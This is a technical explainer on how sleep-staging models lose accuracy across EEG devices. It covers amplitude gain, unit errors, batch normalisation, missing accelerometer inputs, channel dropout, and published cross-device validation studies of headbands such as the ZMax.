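A gain of 0.6 lowers the power in every band by 4.4 dB. An epoch with 33 dB of slow-wave power on the source device then has 28.6 dB on the target, and a tree that splits at 30 dB sends it down the wrong branch. The difference between two bands doesn't change, because both shift by the same amount. If a model's score is a weighted sum of log-powers, the score shifts by −4.4 times the sum of the weights. Gain has no effect on the score if the weights sum to zero, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

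YASA, a widely used tree-based scorer, combines many small trees through gradient boosting, using LightGBM. According to Snooz Toolbox's *Score Sleep Stages with YASA*, the program smooths its features over time and rescales the smoothed values for each night. This rescaling removes a constant shift of −4.4 dB, but any log-power feature that reached the trees without being rescaled would still carry the shift.

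Some neural networks also use power directly. One of the three networks that Bomatter and Gouk tested converts the EEG into covariance matrices, which contain the power of each channel and how much each pair of channels varies together. A gain of 0.6 multiplies every entry by 0.36.

If a program mistakenly passes volts to a tree trained on microvolts, every log-power feature falls by 120 dB, far below the range of the training data and therefore below every split on these features. Every epoch then takes the same branch at each of these splits, so a tree with no other kind of feature would assign the same stage to the entire night.

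### Neural networks with and without biases

A basic neural network repeats two steps. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant called a bias. An activation function then transforms each sum. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer produces one score per stage, and the network's answer is the stage with the highest score.

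Without biases, this kind of network gives the same answer at any positive gain. Multiplying the input x by a gain g multiplies each weighted sum by g, and ReLU preserves the factor:

W(gx) = g(Wx)

ReLU(gz) = g × ReLU(z)

The factor g passes through every layer to the final scores. Suppose these are 4.0 for N3 and 1.5 for N2. At a gain of 0.6 they become 2.4 and 0.9, so the model still predicts N3. But the probabilities change, because they depend on the gap between the scores, which narrows from 2.5 to 1.5. If these are the only two stages, the probability of N3 falls from 0.92 to 0.82.

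This protection requires all the channels to change by the same factor, so a device that weakens only the left side can still alter the answer. Activation functions that level off at high values, such as the sigmoid, don't preserve the factor. ReLU doesn't preserve it either if the signal is upside down, because the values it used to keep are now negative and become zero. Moving between the ZMax and mastoid-referenced EEG, which have opposite polarities, could therefore cause errors even in a network without biases.

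A network without biases also can't learn the rule in the worked example. Without the bias of −7.5, the score is 0.1 × amplitude, which is positive for every wave, so the network would label every epoch N3. To tell the stages apart, it has to compare one part of the signal with another, such as slow waves with faster activity.

Biases make absolute cut-offs possible, and they don't shrink with the signal. The effect is easiest to see by taking the gain outside the bracket:

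W(gx) + b = g(Wx + b/g)

The network behaves as if the signal were unchanged and every bias were divided by the gain. At a gain of 0.6, the bias of −7.5 acts like −12.5. The 100 µV wave still contributes 10, which is enough to outweigh a bias of −7.5 but not one of −12.5. Larger waves can still outweigh the bias, as the 150 µV row of the table shows, so even in a network with biases, the gain doesn't change the answer for every epoch.

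The same formula shows the effect of a unit error. If a file is in volts, the weighted sums in the first layer are almost zero, so the biases alone determine the output, and the network gives nearly the same scores for every epoch of the night. If the file is in nanovolts, the weighted sums are so large that the biases have almost no effect.

### Stored statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it:

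output = γ × (value − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

In training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the whole batch comes from one device, the layer corrects for that device's gain during training. But when the finished network runs on new recordings, the layer normally uses averages of μ and σ that it stored during training. Those averages describe the source device, so the layer doesn't correct for a different device's gain.

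For example, a value inside the network might average 50 on the source device, with a standard deviation of 20. A value of 90 is then unusually high, and the layer normalizes it to (90 − 50) / 20 = 2. If the same event produces 54 on the target device, the layer computes (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2, which is close to average. Using the target device's own mean of 30 and standard deviation of 12 would give (54 − 30) / 12 = 2, the same result as on the source device.

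Once μ and σ are fixed, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies its input by a constant and adds a bias, which is β − γμ/σ if we ignore ε. Network designers often omit the bias from the preceding layer because it would be redundant. Even if no other layer has a bias, this one can make the network depend on absolute amplitude. Layers that calculate their mean and standard deviation from the current recording don't have this problem.

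### Fixed artefact limits

Programs often discard stretches of signal whose amplitude exceeds a fixed limit, on the assumption that a movement or a loose electrode caused them. Suppose the limit is 250 µV. A device with a gain of 1.67 records a 160 µV slow wave as 267 µV, and the program discards it. Most of the signal lost this way comes from the deepest sleep, where waves are largest. A device with a gain of 0.6 records a 350 µV movement artefact as 210 µV, which is below the limit, so the program keeps it and the model has to assign it a sleep stage.

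If researchers calculate kappa, the agreement score, only from the epochs that remain, a program that rejected an hour of N3 may still score well. The comparison is fairer if they report how many epochs of each stage the program rejected.

A model can also learn to recognise artefacts from labelled examples, as the *ezscore-f* models do. This avoids setting an amplitude limit by hand, but the model may still learn one if most artefacts in its training data were large.

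### *ezscore-f* and the DCM patch

*ezscore-f* is the closest published case to the worked example because it offers one model for raw amplitudes and another for normalised signals. It reports that most public sleep classifiers were trained on scalp EEG from PSG and generalise poorly to forehead recordings. It attributes this to electrode placement, different references, and artefacts from movement and shifting electrodes. Its abstract doesn't list amplitude as a separate cause, although changing the reference usually changes the amplitude.

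The developers responded by training on two datasets, Wearanize+ and Donders2022, in which people wore a forehead device and a clinical PSG system at the same time. They also added a category for artefacts. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* reports 100 participants with paired recordings in Wearanize+. Training on forehead signals sets the learned cut-offs to suit the ZMax's signal, but it doesn't by itself make the raw-amplitude model tolerant of a different gain.

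The raw-amplitude version is for live use, probably because the mean and standard deviation of a whole night aren't available until the night is over. Live applications, which the DCM forehead patch is built for, are therefore left with the version that is more vulnerable to a change of device.

Coon and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *ezscore-f*, describe a system that uses live sleep staging to trigger sounds and cool the bed. In a typical protocol, a 50-millisecond burst of noise plays 400 milliseconds after a slow wave crosses a threshold, and their system works similarly. Signal size can therefore affect both the model's identification of deep sleep and the detection of slow waves. With the gain of 0.6 in the worked example, the model would miss 93% of N3 epochs, so a system that played sounds only in N3 would play none during nearly all of the sleep it was meant to enhance.

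According to the paper, the patch's amplifier is the ADS1299, a chip with a selectable gain. Software needs the gain setting to convert the chip's output to microvolts. If it uses a gain of 24 when the chip is set to 12, every wave comes out at half its true size. One sleep configuration has five sensors, and the user can wire the channels against a shared reference or in pairs.

The choice of reference electrode could decide whether a raw-amplitude model works. A DCM wired like the ZMax, with each side of the forehead measured against the middle, should give waves about the same size as the ZMax's if the conversion to microvolts is right. With a mastoid reference, Jongejan and colleagues' figure implies waves about 1.67 times as large, and they would also be upside down. In the worked example, a gain of that size turned 69% of N2 epochs into N3. Coon and colleagues don't specify which wiring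 they used for sleep staging, their filter settings or typical amplitudes.

The patch also has a motion sensor, but the *ezscore-f* models don't appear to need one. NIDRA, a free program that runs them, takes only a left and a right EEG file. A missing accelerometer can disable other models, but it shouldn't affect these.

### How much evidence supports the use on other devices?

According to its abstract, *ezscore-f* generalises well to forehead devices other than the one it was trained on. The abstract gives the DCM and the CGX PatchEEG as examples, but it doesn't identify which devices the developers tested, and it reports neither a kappa nor a number of recordings for them. Coon and colleagues write that the DCM has already been validated for automated sleep staging, citing *ezscore-f*. Their paper describes the equipment and contains no staging results from the patch, so it isn't a second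 piece of evidence.

They also write that linking the bed's cooling to the live decoder guarantees the right timing. This depends on the decoder being accurate on the DCM, which the paper doesn't test.

The NIDRA manual reports that one of the models, ez6moe, agrees with expert-scored PSG about as well as human experts agree with each other, and particularly well for wakefulness, N2 and REM. It does not include N3, the stage most exposed to a change in amplitude, among the stages with particularly high agreement. Zerr (2025), in *NIDRA v0.2.3*, recommends the models for two-channel EEG wearables and gives the ZMax as the example. If the comparison with PSG used ZMax recordings, as seems likely, it shows that the model works on new nights from the device it was trained on.

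The only figures that might concern other hardware come from a manufacturer. CGX's *Sleep EEG Monitoring for At-Home Studies* advertises a sleep scorer based on *ezscore-f* for the company's own forehead patch. It cites a check against expert labels on a public forehead EEG dataset with 19 people and 19,547 valid epochs, about one night per person. CGX reports that agreement was strongest in N2, N3 and REM, but it doesn't publish a kappa or name the device that recorded the dataset. The check may therefore not have involved the company's patch, or any change of device at all.

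A model with fixed cut-offs could still work on both the ZMax and another forehead device. The ZMax's small waves probably come mostly from its reference, so another forehead device with the same electrode positions and correctly converted units should produce similar amplitudes. Success on both wouldn't show that the model tolerates a change in amplitude, because the amplitudes would hardly differ.

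Running both versions of *ezscore-f* on the same nights from a second device would distinguish between these explanations. If the raw version missed N3 and the normalised version detected it, amplitude would be the likely cause. If both missed it, the cause would more likely be lost information or a change in the signal's shape. The *ezscore-f* abstract doesn't include such a comparison.

People who use the raw version on a new device also have little guidance on units. A recording in the European Data Format, which NIDRA reads, stores each channel's scale and unit. But NIDRA also accepts a plain array of numbers with no unit attached, which Zerr recommends for real-time applications. The manual lists settings for an array's sampling rate and channel names but not for its unit, and it doesn't specify whether ez6moe or its sibling, ez6, works on raw amplitudes. The public download page for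 the ezscore package has no description. Someone who passes volts instead of microvolts would have to notice the mistake from the results.

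## What happens when the new device has no accelerometer?

A new device can lack one of the model's inputs. This is sensor-set shift, a form of device shift in which the source and target devices record different sets of signals. The ZMax and Dreem headbands both have an accelerometer, but the ear-EEG system and the home PSG montage don't. If a model was trained on a headband's EEG and movement data, someone has to decide what to substitute for the movement data on those other systems. Models that use only EEG, as those in *ezscore-f* appear to, avoid this problem.

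### What movement adds to EEG

Carter and Tarassenko (2026) point out in *Hypnos* that EEG often looks similar in wakefulness and REM sleep. A headband has no separate eye channels to tell them apart. Movement helps because most muscles are nearly paralysed in REM sleep, so a person who has just rolled over is probably awake. It can also help distinguish light sleep from drowsy wakefulness, which is hard to do by EEG alone. *Correlating electroconvulsive therapy response to electroencephalographic markers* describes the Dreem's accelerometer as an aid to staging sleep, detecting brief arousals and measuring breathing effort.

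Stillness is much weaker evidence of sleep than movement is of wakefulness, because people also lie still while awake. Actigraphy, which estimates sleep from a movement sensor usually worn on the wrist, therefore has trouble telling sleep from motionless wakefulness. According to *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment*, this is a particular problem for patients with fragmented sleep. When *Automating sleep stage classification using wireless, wearable sensors* compared the ActiWatch, a commercial wrist device, with PSG, the ActiWatch recognised 96.4% of sleep epochs but only 38.5% of wake epochs. Movement also does little to separate REM from the other sleep stages. After reviewing earlier work, Tallal, Agrawal and Kshirsagar (2026) conclude in *Wearable Sleep-Stage Classification* that accelerometers mainly help to identify wakefulness.

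A model trained on both signals normally learns to treat movement as strong evidence of wakefulness and stillness as moderate evidence of sleep. Treating stillness as evidence of sleep causes problems when the accelerometer is missing.

### Filling the empty input

The safest outcome is for the program to stop with an error and produce no sleep stages. Many networks do this automatically, because a first layer built for two EEG channels and three accelerometer axes can't process a file with only two channels. But a user can easily bypass the error by adding three channels of zeros, and the program will then produce a full night of ordinary-looking sleep stages.

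What those zeros mean depends on how the developers prepared the movement data:

- In raw accelerometer data, which include gravity, zeros on all three axes would mean free fall, which the model has never encountered in a sleeper.
- In a movement trace like the one Sikder and colleagues computed, zero means that the sleeper is perfectly still.
- In a channel rescaled to a mean of zero, as in *OSF*, zero means the average value for the night. Sleepers are still for most of the night, so the average of a movement channel is usually close to stillness as well.

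Filling the channel with its training-data average has the same weakness, and the average is also a poor guess at the missing signal. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) hid 6 of the 26 signals in day-long wearable recordings and tried to fill them in. The mean squared error was 1.30 with average filling and 0.21 with their trained model.

A program can predict the missing movement data from the remaining signals, or the developers can train a separate model that doesn't use an accelerometer. The separate model is the cleanest solution, but training it requires access to the training data.

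### A worked example: wake or sleep?

Suppose the EEG in one epoch implies a 0.60 probability of wake, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the source data, people were motionless in 30% of wake epochs and 95% of sleep epochs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these rates don't vary with the EEG within wake or within sleep.

If the accelerometer shows stillness, the model multiplies the odds by 0.30 / 0.95:

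1.5 × 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.47

Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of 0.32, so the model classifies the person as asleep. This is the right calculation if the person really was still. But if the device has no accelerometer and a program has filled the channel with zeros, the same calculation lowers the probability of wakefulness from 0.60 to 0.32, and changes the classification from awake to asleep, without any measurement of movement.

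The error affects every epoch of the night. The model now classifies an epoch as wake only if the odds of wake based on the EEG alone exceed 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1. This raises the required probability from 0.50 to 0.76. The model also never receives the evidence that would correct the error, since a real movement would have multiplied the odds of wake by 0.70 / 0.05, or 14.

It may seem that a zero input should drop out of the calculation, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Writing the same model as a sum of log-odds shows why it doesn't. With m = 0 for stillness and m = 1 for movement,

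log-odds of wake = log-odds from EEG − 1.15 + 3.79 × m

Setting m to zero removes the last term but leaves the −1.15, which is the evidence from stillness that training has built into the model's bias. In this simple model, an input of 0.30 would cancel it. Using the average m from the training data would not, because that average would be only 0.115 if people were awake for 10% of the night. A decision tree that splits on whether m is above 0.5 has no neutral value for m.

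The correct method is to consider each movement value that could have occurred, calculate the prediction for it, and weight the predictions by how likely each value is given the EEG:

P(wake | EEG) = Σ P(wake | EEG, m) × P(m | EEG)

In this epoch, the probability of stillness is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for movement. The model would give wakefulness a probability of 0.32 if the person was still and 0.95 if they moved. The weighted average is 0.56 × 0.32 + 0.44 × 0.95, or 0.60. This matches the probability from EEG alone, as it should, because a missing sensor provides no evidence either way.

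The weights must be specific to the epoch. Over the whole night in this example, people are motionless in 88.5% of epochs. Using that figure instead of 56% gives a probability of 0.39 and the wrong decision.

| Treatment of the missing accelerometer | Probability of wake | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zeros, meaning stillness | 0.32 | Sleep |
| Fill with the training average (0.115) | 0.42 | Sleep |
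| Fill with the likeliest value given the EEG (stillness) | 0.32 | Sleep |
| Average the predictions, using whole-night movement rates | 0.39 | Sleep |
| Average the predictions, using movement rates given the EEG | 0.60 | Wake |
| Use a well-trained model that has only ever received EEG | 0.60 | Wake |

The example's figures are invented, and real stillness may be weaker evidence of sleep. The ActiWatch classified 61.5% of wake epochs and 96.4% of sleep epochs as sleep. If a model had learned from that output and a program filled in "sleep" whenever it was missing, the probability of wakefulness would fall from 0.60 to 0.49, just enough to reverse the decision. The harm from zeros therefore depends on how much quiet wakefulness the training data contained.

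### Why a good prediction can still mislead

The third row of the table shows the problem with predicting the missing signal. Stillness is the best single guess, at 56%, but the model then uses the guess as if it were a measurement. Drawing many plausible movement signals and averaging the resulting predictions would avoid this, if the draws reflect the true uncertainty.

Weng, Luo and Shao (2026), in *VCR*, found a related problem in wristband recordings of 15 people doing everyday activities. They removed the accelerometer signal, had two models reconstruct it, and fed each reconstruction back in. LSM-2 reconstructed the signal more accurately than their own model, VCR (mean absolute error 0.426 against 0.509). But LSM-2's reconstruction changed the model's internal representation of the recording more (cosine similarity to the original 0.732 against 0.813, where 1 would mean no change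 in direction). In LSM-2, larger changes went with larger drops in the probability of the correct activity (correlation 0.56).

VCR's developers argue that a model that has to produce details it can't infer from the other sensors will invent them. VCR splits each signal into a part shared with other sensors' signals and a part specific to that sensor. During training, it predicts only the shared part of a missing signal, and if two or three of its four sensors are missing, it predicts none of the missing signals. The developers ran the comparison themselves, on activity recognition, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in sleep staging.

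### How much information goes with the accelerometer?

No treatment of the missing input can restore the information that the accelerometer would have provided. To measure that loss, researchers can train one model with the sensor and another without it. Allocca, Ma and colleagues (2019) did this in *Validation of ‘Somnivore’, a Machine Learning Algorithm for Automated Scoring and Analysis*, using five pigeons that carried a small recorder for EEG and head movement. For each recording, they trained their program, Somnivore, on 100 hand-scored four-second epochs of each sleep or wake state and used it to score the rest. They did this with both signals, with EEG alone and with the accelerometer alone.

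The table gives the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of epochs given a label that deserved it) with sensitivity (the share of epochs deserving the label that got it):

F = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Signals used for training and scoring | Wake | Non-REM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG and accelerometer | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| EEG only | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
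| Accelerometer only | 0.95 | 0.83 | Could not classify |

Without the accelerometer, the wake score fell by 0.10 and the REM score by 0.15. The accelerometer alone identified wakefulness almost as well as both signals together. Each classifier was trained on the signals it received, so the experiment measures the effect of losing information, not the failure of an unadapted model. A model trained with accelerometer data and then given zeros in its place would probably score lower than the classifier in the EEG-only row.

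Five birds are a small sample, and the scoring method may have favoured the accelerometer. The scorer watched video as well as the EEG and looked for immobility, closed eyes and a dropping head, so the sleep labels depended partly on movement. PSG scoring in humans depends less on it.

The same study suggests a smaller loss for wakefulness in people. When Allocca and colleagues reduced 52 human recordings to a single EEG channel, the wake score fell from 0.91 to 0.89, while REM fell from 0.87 to 0.80. In rats and mice, removing the neck muscle signal lowered wake from 0.95 to 0.93 and REM from 0.91 to 0.74. These tests removed eye and muscle channels rather than an accelerometer, but those channels also help to separate REM from wakefulness.

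A headband study by Melo, da Silva Vallim and colleagues (2024), *Validation of a sleep staging classification model for healthy adults*, had a similar result. They recorded 23 people with PSG, a wrist actigraph and a single-channel EEG headband, which was flexible for 12 people and rigid for 11. Without actigraphy, the F1-score (another name for the F-measure) fell from 98.4% to 97.7% with the flexible headband and from 96.9% to 95.3% with the rigid one. Melo and colleagues concluded that actigraphy was not an important feature.

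That conclusion fits the overall scores better than it fits N1. Without actigraphy, the error rate for N1 rose from 9.8% to 15.7% with the flexible headband and from 17.0% to 27.7% with the rigid one. These increases can be hard to see in an overall score because N1 is a small part of the night. If N1 made up 5% of epochs, the increase with the flexible headband would affect only 0.3% of all epochs.

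The overall scores are also surprisingly high, given how often expert scorers disagree. This may be because epochs from the same person appeared in both the training and test data. The study's abstract mentions fivefold cross-validation and an 80–20 split but doesn't specify whether either kept each person's epochs together. If not, the EEG features may be less sufficient for a new person than the scores suggest.

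The volunteers were also healthy, and healthy adults usually spend little of the night awake. Actigraphy might matter more in people with insomnia, who lie awake for longer, but the benefit would be limited because actigraphy is poor at detecting when someone is awake but lying still.

### Removing the sensor after training

Weng and colleagues trained sleep-staging models on four wristband signals (pulse, skin conductance, acceleration and temperature), then tested them without the acceleration data, as if someone had used an unadapted model on a device with no accelerometer. The recordings came from 13 people and included no EEG.

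| Model | Kappa with all sensors | Kappa without accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard network | 0.110 | −0.009 |
| SimCLR | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| LSM-2 | 0.339 | 0.238 |
| MSN | 0.179 | 0.265 |
| VCR, fully retrained for sleep staging | 0.252 | 0.170 |
| VCR, with only a final layer trained for sleep staging | 0.248 | 0.300 |

SimCLR's other scores match those of a model that gives every epoch the same stage. For two of the models in the table, though, kappa was higher without the accelerometer. With only 13 people and low agreement even with the accelerometer, much of this variation could be chance. The results show that a model can collapse when a sensor is missing, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much performance is usually lost. A model that also had EEG would have more data to use when the accelerometer was missing.

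The effect is clearer when the task depends heavily on movement. Xu and colleagues removed accelerometer data from the input to models that recognise 20 kinds of exercise. The F1-score of LSM-2, which marks gaps as missing and leaves them out of its calculations, fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Its predecessor, which had learned from recordings with the gaps filled in, fell from 0.47 to 0.14. LSM-2's way of handling gaps reduced the loss, but its score still fell by more than half.

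### Training with missing channels

A developer can prepare a model for missing sensors by randomly hiding some of its inputs during training. This is called channel dropout, or modality dropout when it hides every channel from one kind of sensor. In the worked example, the model would sometimes have to classify an epoch from EEG alone. Cross-entropy loss would then push its output towards 0.60, the true probability given the EEG, and the developer would not need to calculate the average over possible movements.

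This works only if the model can distinguish a hidden channel from a still sleeper. Suppose the developer hides the accelerometer half the time by setting m to zero, which is also the value for stillness. Among epochs with the same EEG as in the example, some zeros would then be hidden channels, where the probability of wakefulness is 0.60, and others would be real stillness, where it is 0.32. The model's best single estimate for a zero would be 0.50, which is too low for hidden channels and too high for real stillness. The developer can solve this by adding a separate input that marks the channel as missing or by leaving the channel out of the calculation.

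*wav2sleep* (2024) takes the second approach. In training, it randomly hides signals from the part of the network that combines them. In use, it combines only the available signals, so missing ones need no substitutes. *A Deep Generative Model for Five-Class Sleep Staging with Arbitrary Sensor Input* (2024) trains on one signal at a time and combines the available signals only when it stages a recording. Its developers tested it on 36 signals and combinations of them.

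*OSF* tested channel dropout by hiding a random half of the channels while training a sleep model on PSG. It measured sleep staging by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Adding channel dropout to a method that already hid stretches of time raised this score from 81.4 to 90.4, even with every channel present at the test. The score was 90.0 with only the EEG and eye channels that a headband might record, but 65.9 with only breathing signals, so dropout couldn't make up for losing the brain signals. Hiding 10% or 90% of channels worked less well than hiding half.

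Carter and Tarassenko found a much smaller benefit in Hypnos, a model trained on eight PSG signals. They tested it on three reduced sets: one EEG channel, the eye channels, and heart and breathing signals. Average kappa was 0.659 when no signals were hidden in training, 0.672 with random hiding, and 0.676 with a method that split the signals into random groups and processed each group separately. Neither method reduced performance with all eight signals.

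Neither of these models uses an accelerometer. *PULSE* (2026) tested modality dropout on a model that does use a motion sensor, though for daily activities, not sleep. When the motion sensor was missing, the network scored 0.074 higher if it had been trained with a 30% chance of losing each kind of signal than if it had been trained without dropout. The comparison used only five rounds of training and testing, and its p-value was 0.093, so the gain could be due to chance. Dropout did not hurt performance when all the sensors were present.

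### AnySleep

AnySleep is a sleep-staging network that accepts any number of EEG and eye channels in any order. Grieger, Raskob and colleagues (2026), in *AnySleep*, describe a design in which the early layers process each channel separately with the same weights. At 13 points in the network, an attention module gives each channel a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted sum:

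combined signal = w₁ × channel 1 + w₂ × channel 2 + …

A missing channel is left out of this sum, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If three channels have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is missing, the other two weights become 0.625 and 0.375. The input to the later layers keeps the same shape, so the missing channel doesn't need to be filled with zeros.

Grieger and colleagues also trained the network on incomplete recordings. For each training batch, the program chose a number of channels from 1 to 10, with smaller numbers more likely, and then picked that many at random from each recording. About a third of the batches had a single channel per recording. The full collection contained 20,589 nights from 28 datasets, 15 of which were used only for testing.

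AnySleep's macro F1, the average F-measure over the five sleep stages, was 0.771 with six EEG channels and one eye channel, 0.760 with the best pairs of channels, and 0.710 with a single channel from the back of the head, its worst result. Replacing the eye channel with another EEG channel lowered the score slightly, which suggests that adding a different kind of signal helps more than adding another EEG channel.

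U-Sleep, which expects one EEG and one eye channel in fixed positions, was far more sensitive to its inputs. Swapping the two channels lowered its macro F1 by 0.16 to 0.20 on average, although the recording contained the same information. Putting channels in the wrong order can therefore hurt performance more than removing a channel does in a network designed to handle missing channels.

AnySleep doesn't use accelerometer data, so it runs the same way on headbands with and without a motion sensor, but it loses any information movement could have added. Grieger and colleagues also considered including chin muscle activity but left it out because early experiments showed no improvement. The network's tolerance of missing channels comes from training on clinical PSG recordings and remains untested on a headband's noisier signals. They list data from mobile devices as future work.

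## How much accuracy do sleep-staging models lose on another device?

Building a scorer for a particular headband avoids a change of device but doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Jafarzadeh Esfahani, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the sleep EEG headband ZMax*, tested two such scorers on 135 nights during which people wore a ZMax and a PSG system together. ZLab, Hypnodyne's scoring service for its own headband, agreed with human scorers at a kappa of 0.60, which is only just within the usual range of agreement between laboratories. DreamentoScorer, an open-source model that the researchers trained on ZMax recordings, reached 0.72.

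More sensors didn't help ZLab, which reportedly combines the EEG with the headband's accelerometer and pulse sensor, while DreamentoScorer uses only the two EEG channels. But DreamentoScorer had the advantage of training on recordings labelled by the same human scorers as the test nights, so it could learn their habits. Its developers trained it on most of the recordings and tested it on the rest, changing the split until they had tested it on every night.

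DreamentoScorer could also learn one man's sleep patterns, because 43 of the 135 nights were his. When the developers trained and tested it on his nights alone, kappa was 0.83, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 in the other three groups. ZLab's kappa was between 0.58 and 0.61 in all four groups. The study excluded nearly half of about 250 paired nights, mostly because too much of the signal was unusable, so these figures describe fairly clean recordings.

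### Errors that cancel out

ZLab's average amount of deep sleep (N3) is close to correct over all 135 nights, but less accurate within individual groups. The table gives average minutes of N3 per night for the two largest groups and for all nights.

| Nights | Human scorers | ZLab | DreamentoScorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 nights from young adults | 140 | 96 | 133 |
| 43 nights from one man, aged 35 | 55 | 108 | 61 |
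| All 135 nights | 103 | 99 | 106 |

ZLab found far too little N3 in the young adults and about twice as much as it should have in the man. These errors cancelled out in the overall average, but across nights the correlation between ZLab's N3 minutes and the human scorers' was only 0.06, compared with 0.69 for DreamentoScorer.

The young adults and the man wore the same kind of headband, so the opposite errors probably came from differences between the sleepers or between the human scorers. One professional scored the young adults' nights. Five university researchers scored the man's, and the most experienced of them settled disagreements. If the researchers applied a stricter standard for N3 than the professional did, ZLab would seem to overcount N3 on the man's nights even if it scored everyone's sleep the same way.

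### A large drop without a change of device

DreamentoScorer's high agreement didn't carry over to another collection of ZMax nights. Parry and Briganti ran Dreamento, the software that contains it, on 74 technically adequate recordings from Wearanize+ and got an average kappa of 0.37. YASA, which was trained on PSG, did better, at 0.45. Dreamento labelled 37% of N2 epochs as N3, while YASA labelled 35% of N3 epochs as N2.

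The headband was the same model as before, so device shift probably doesn't explain the drop from 0.72 to 0.37. The human labels don't seem to be the cause either, because U-Sleep agreed with the Wearanize+ scorer at 0.77 when Sikder and colleagues ran it on the PSG signals. Parry and Briganti blame the electrode arrangement, but DreamentoScorer had reached 0.72 with the same arrangement. Other possible causes are a model fitted too closely to its original sleepers and scorers, a unit error, or poor alignment of the headband and PSG clocks. The study's abstract doesn't give enough detail to choose between them.

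Training on the ZMax may still have helped Dreamento handle noise. On recordings with partly degraded signals, Dreamento scored 0.41 and YASA 0.33. But these recordings made up only 16% of the collection, and Dreamento scored higher on them than on the good recordings, which suggests that chance played a part.

### Three scores from the same night

To measure what a change of device costs, researchers would need three scores from the same nights:

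- **Source score:** the model's agreement with experts on the source device.
- **Transfer score:** the unadapted model's agreement on the target device.
- **Retrained score:** the agreement on the target device after training or fine-tuning on recordings from it.

The total loss is the source score minus the transfer score. Retraining recovers the difference between the retrained score and the transfer score. The remaining loss comes from information that the target device doesn't record or that the model had too little data to learn.

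Published studies usually report only one or two of these scores. Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues give the transfer and retrained scores for U-Sleep on 69 ZMax nights. The network reached a kappa of 0.57 without adaptation and 0.71 after fine-tuning, with training and test nights kept apart. Retraining recovered 0.14, so at least that much of the loss wasn't due to missing information.

No kappa was reported for U-Sleep on the matching PSG recordings. The 0.77 from Wearanize+ is a rough substitute, since it comes from different sleepers and a different scorer. If it applied here, the total loss in kappa would be 0.20, and fine-tuning would have recovered about 70% of it.

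Some of that recovery was unrelated to the hardware. U-Sleep received two forehead EEG channels instead of its usual EEG and eye channels, and fine-tuning could teach it both to use this unusual pair and to score as these particular experts did. The two very different models trained on ZMax nights, U-Sleep and DreamentoScorer, reached almost the same kappa (0.71 and 0.72), which might be close to the limit for the headband's standard electrodes. However, they weren't tested on identical sets of nights.

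### Separate models for a headband and PSG

In *A Deep Learning Strategy for Automatic Sleep Staging* (2021), Casciola, Carlucci and colleagues trained one network on PSG signals and another of the same design on signals from a two-channel Cognionics headband. Twelve people wore both devices while sleeping in a hospital laboratory, and each round of training used 11 people and tested on the twelfth. Average accuracy was 77% with PSG and 74% with the headband. An older method using decision trees and hand-chosen features scored 73% with PSG and 68% with the headband. The paper reports no score for a model trained on PSG and tested on the headband.

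The comparison is well controlled. The sleepers, nights and expert labels were the same, and both systems used the same type of adhesive foam electrode. The PSG network received only two frontal channels, so it had no advantage from extra sensors. However, the headband used the ear on the same side as the reference for each side of the forehead, while the PSG used the opposite ear.

The three-point gap is small compared with the variation between people. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points in both groups, so each average has a standard error of about 3 points. The headband score may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose its artefact limits by trying 16 combinations on the same 12 people.

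Casciola and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify which device a sample came from, and it was right 99% of the time. They use this result to explain why models built for PSG often fail on headbands. It shows that the inputs differ, but not how much the difference matters for staging, because a classifier can identify a device from any consistent difference, including faint background noise that a staging model would ignore. They could have measured the effect on staging by running the PSG network on the headband signals, but they report no such test.

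### A PSG model on a textile headband

In *Generalizable Deep Learning-Based Sleep Staging Approach for Ambulatory Textile Electrode Headband Recordings*, Rusanen, Huttunen and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a single eye-movement channel from clinical PSG recordings, E1–M2 (beside the left eye, referenced to the right mastoid). They then applied it without fine-tuning to recordings from the FocusBand, a headband with dry textile electrodes that its maker originally designed for sports training.

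They chose an eye channel because their earlier work had found that its waves were similar in shape and frequency to the headband's, though the headband's were considerably smaller. Before training and testing, they subtracted each recording's median and divided by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), so the network didn't depend on the signal's absolute voltage.

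| Recordings | People | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical PSG, eye channel | 88 patients with suspected sleep apnoea | 0.73 |
| Home recordings, standard eye channel | 10 healthy volunteers | 0.82 |
| Home recordings, textile headband | The same 10 volunteers, on the same nights | 0.75 |

On the volunteers' nights, changing from the standard electrodes to the headband lowered the network's kappa from 0.82 to 0.75. Comparing the clinical patients' results with the volunteers' headband results would hide this loss and suggest a slight improvement, probably because the patients were harder to score than the volunteers, who were healthy and aged 23 to 37.

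That loss comes from the electrodes, their positions and their contact with the skin, not from the amplifier, because both sets of electrodes fed the same recorder. The test therefore doesn't show how a model would do on a headband with its own amplifier and filters. Rusanen and colleagues also warn that sharing a recorder may have let the signals interfere with each other, which could have made them more alike. With only 10 people, the size of the loss is uncertain, but it is much smaller than the collapse in the worked example of a fixed amplitude cut-off.

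This is partly because the researchers trained on a signal like the one the headband would record. The scorers that Salfi and colleagues applied to a mastoid-referenced ZMax had a similar advantage, because the ZMax's derivation was close to those used in PSG.

### What varied training data may add

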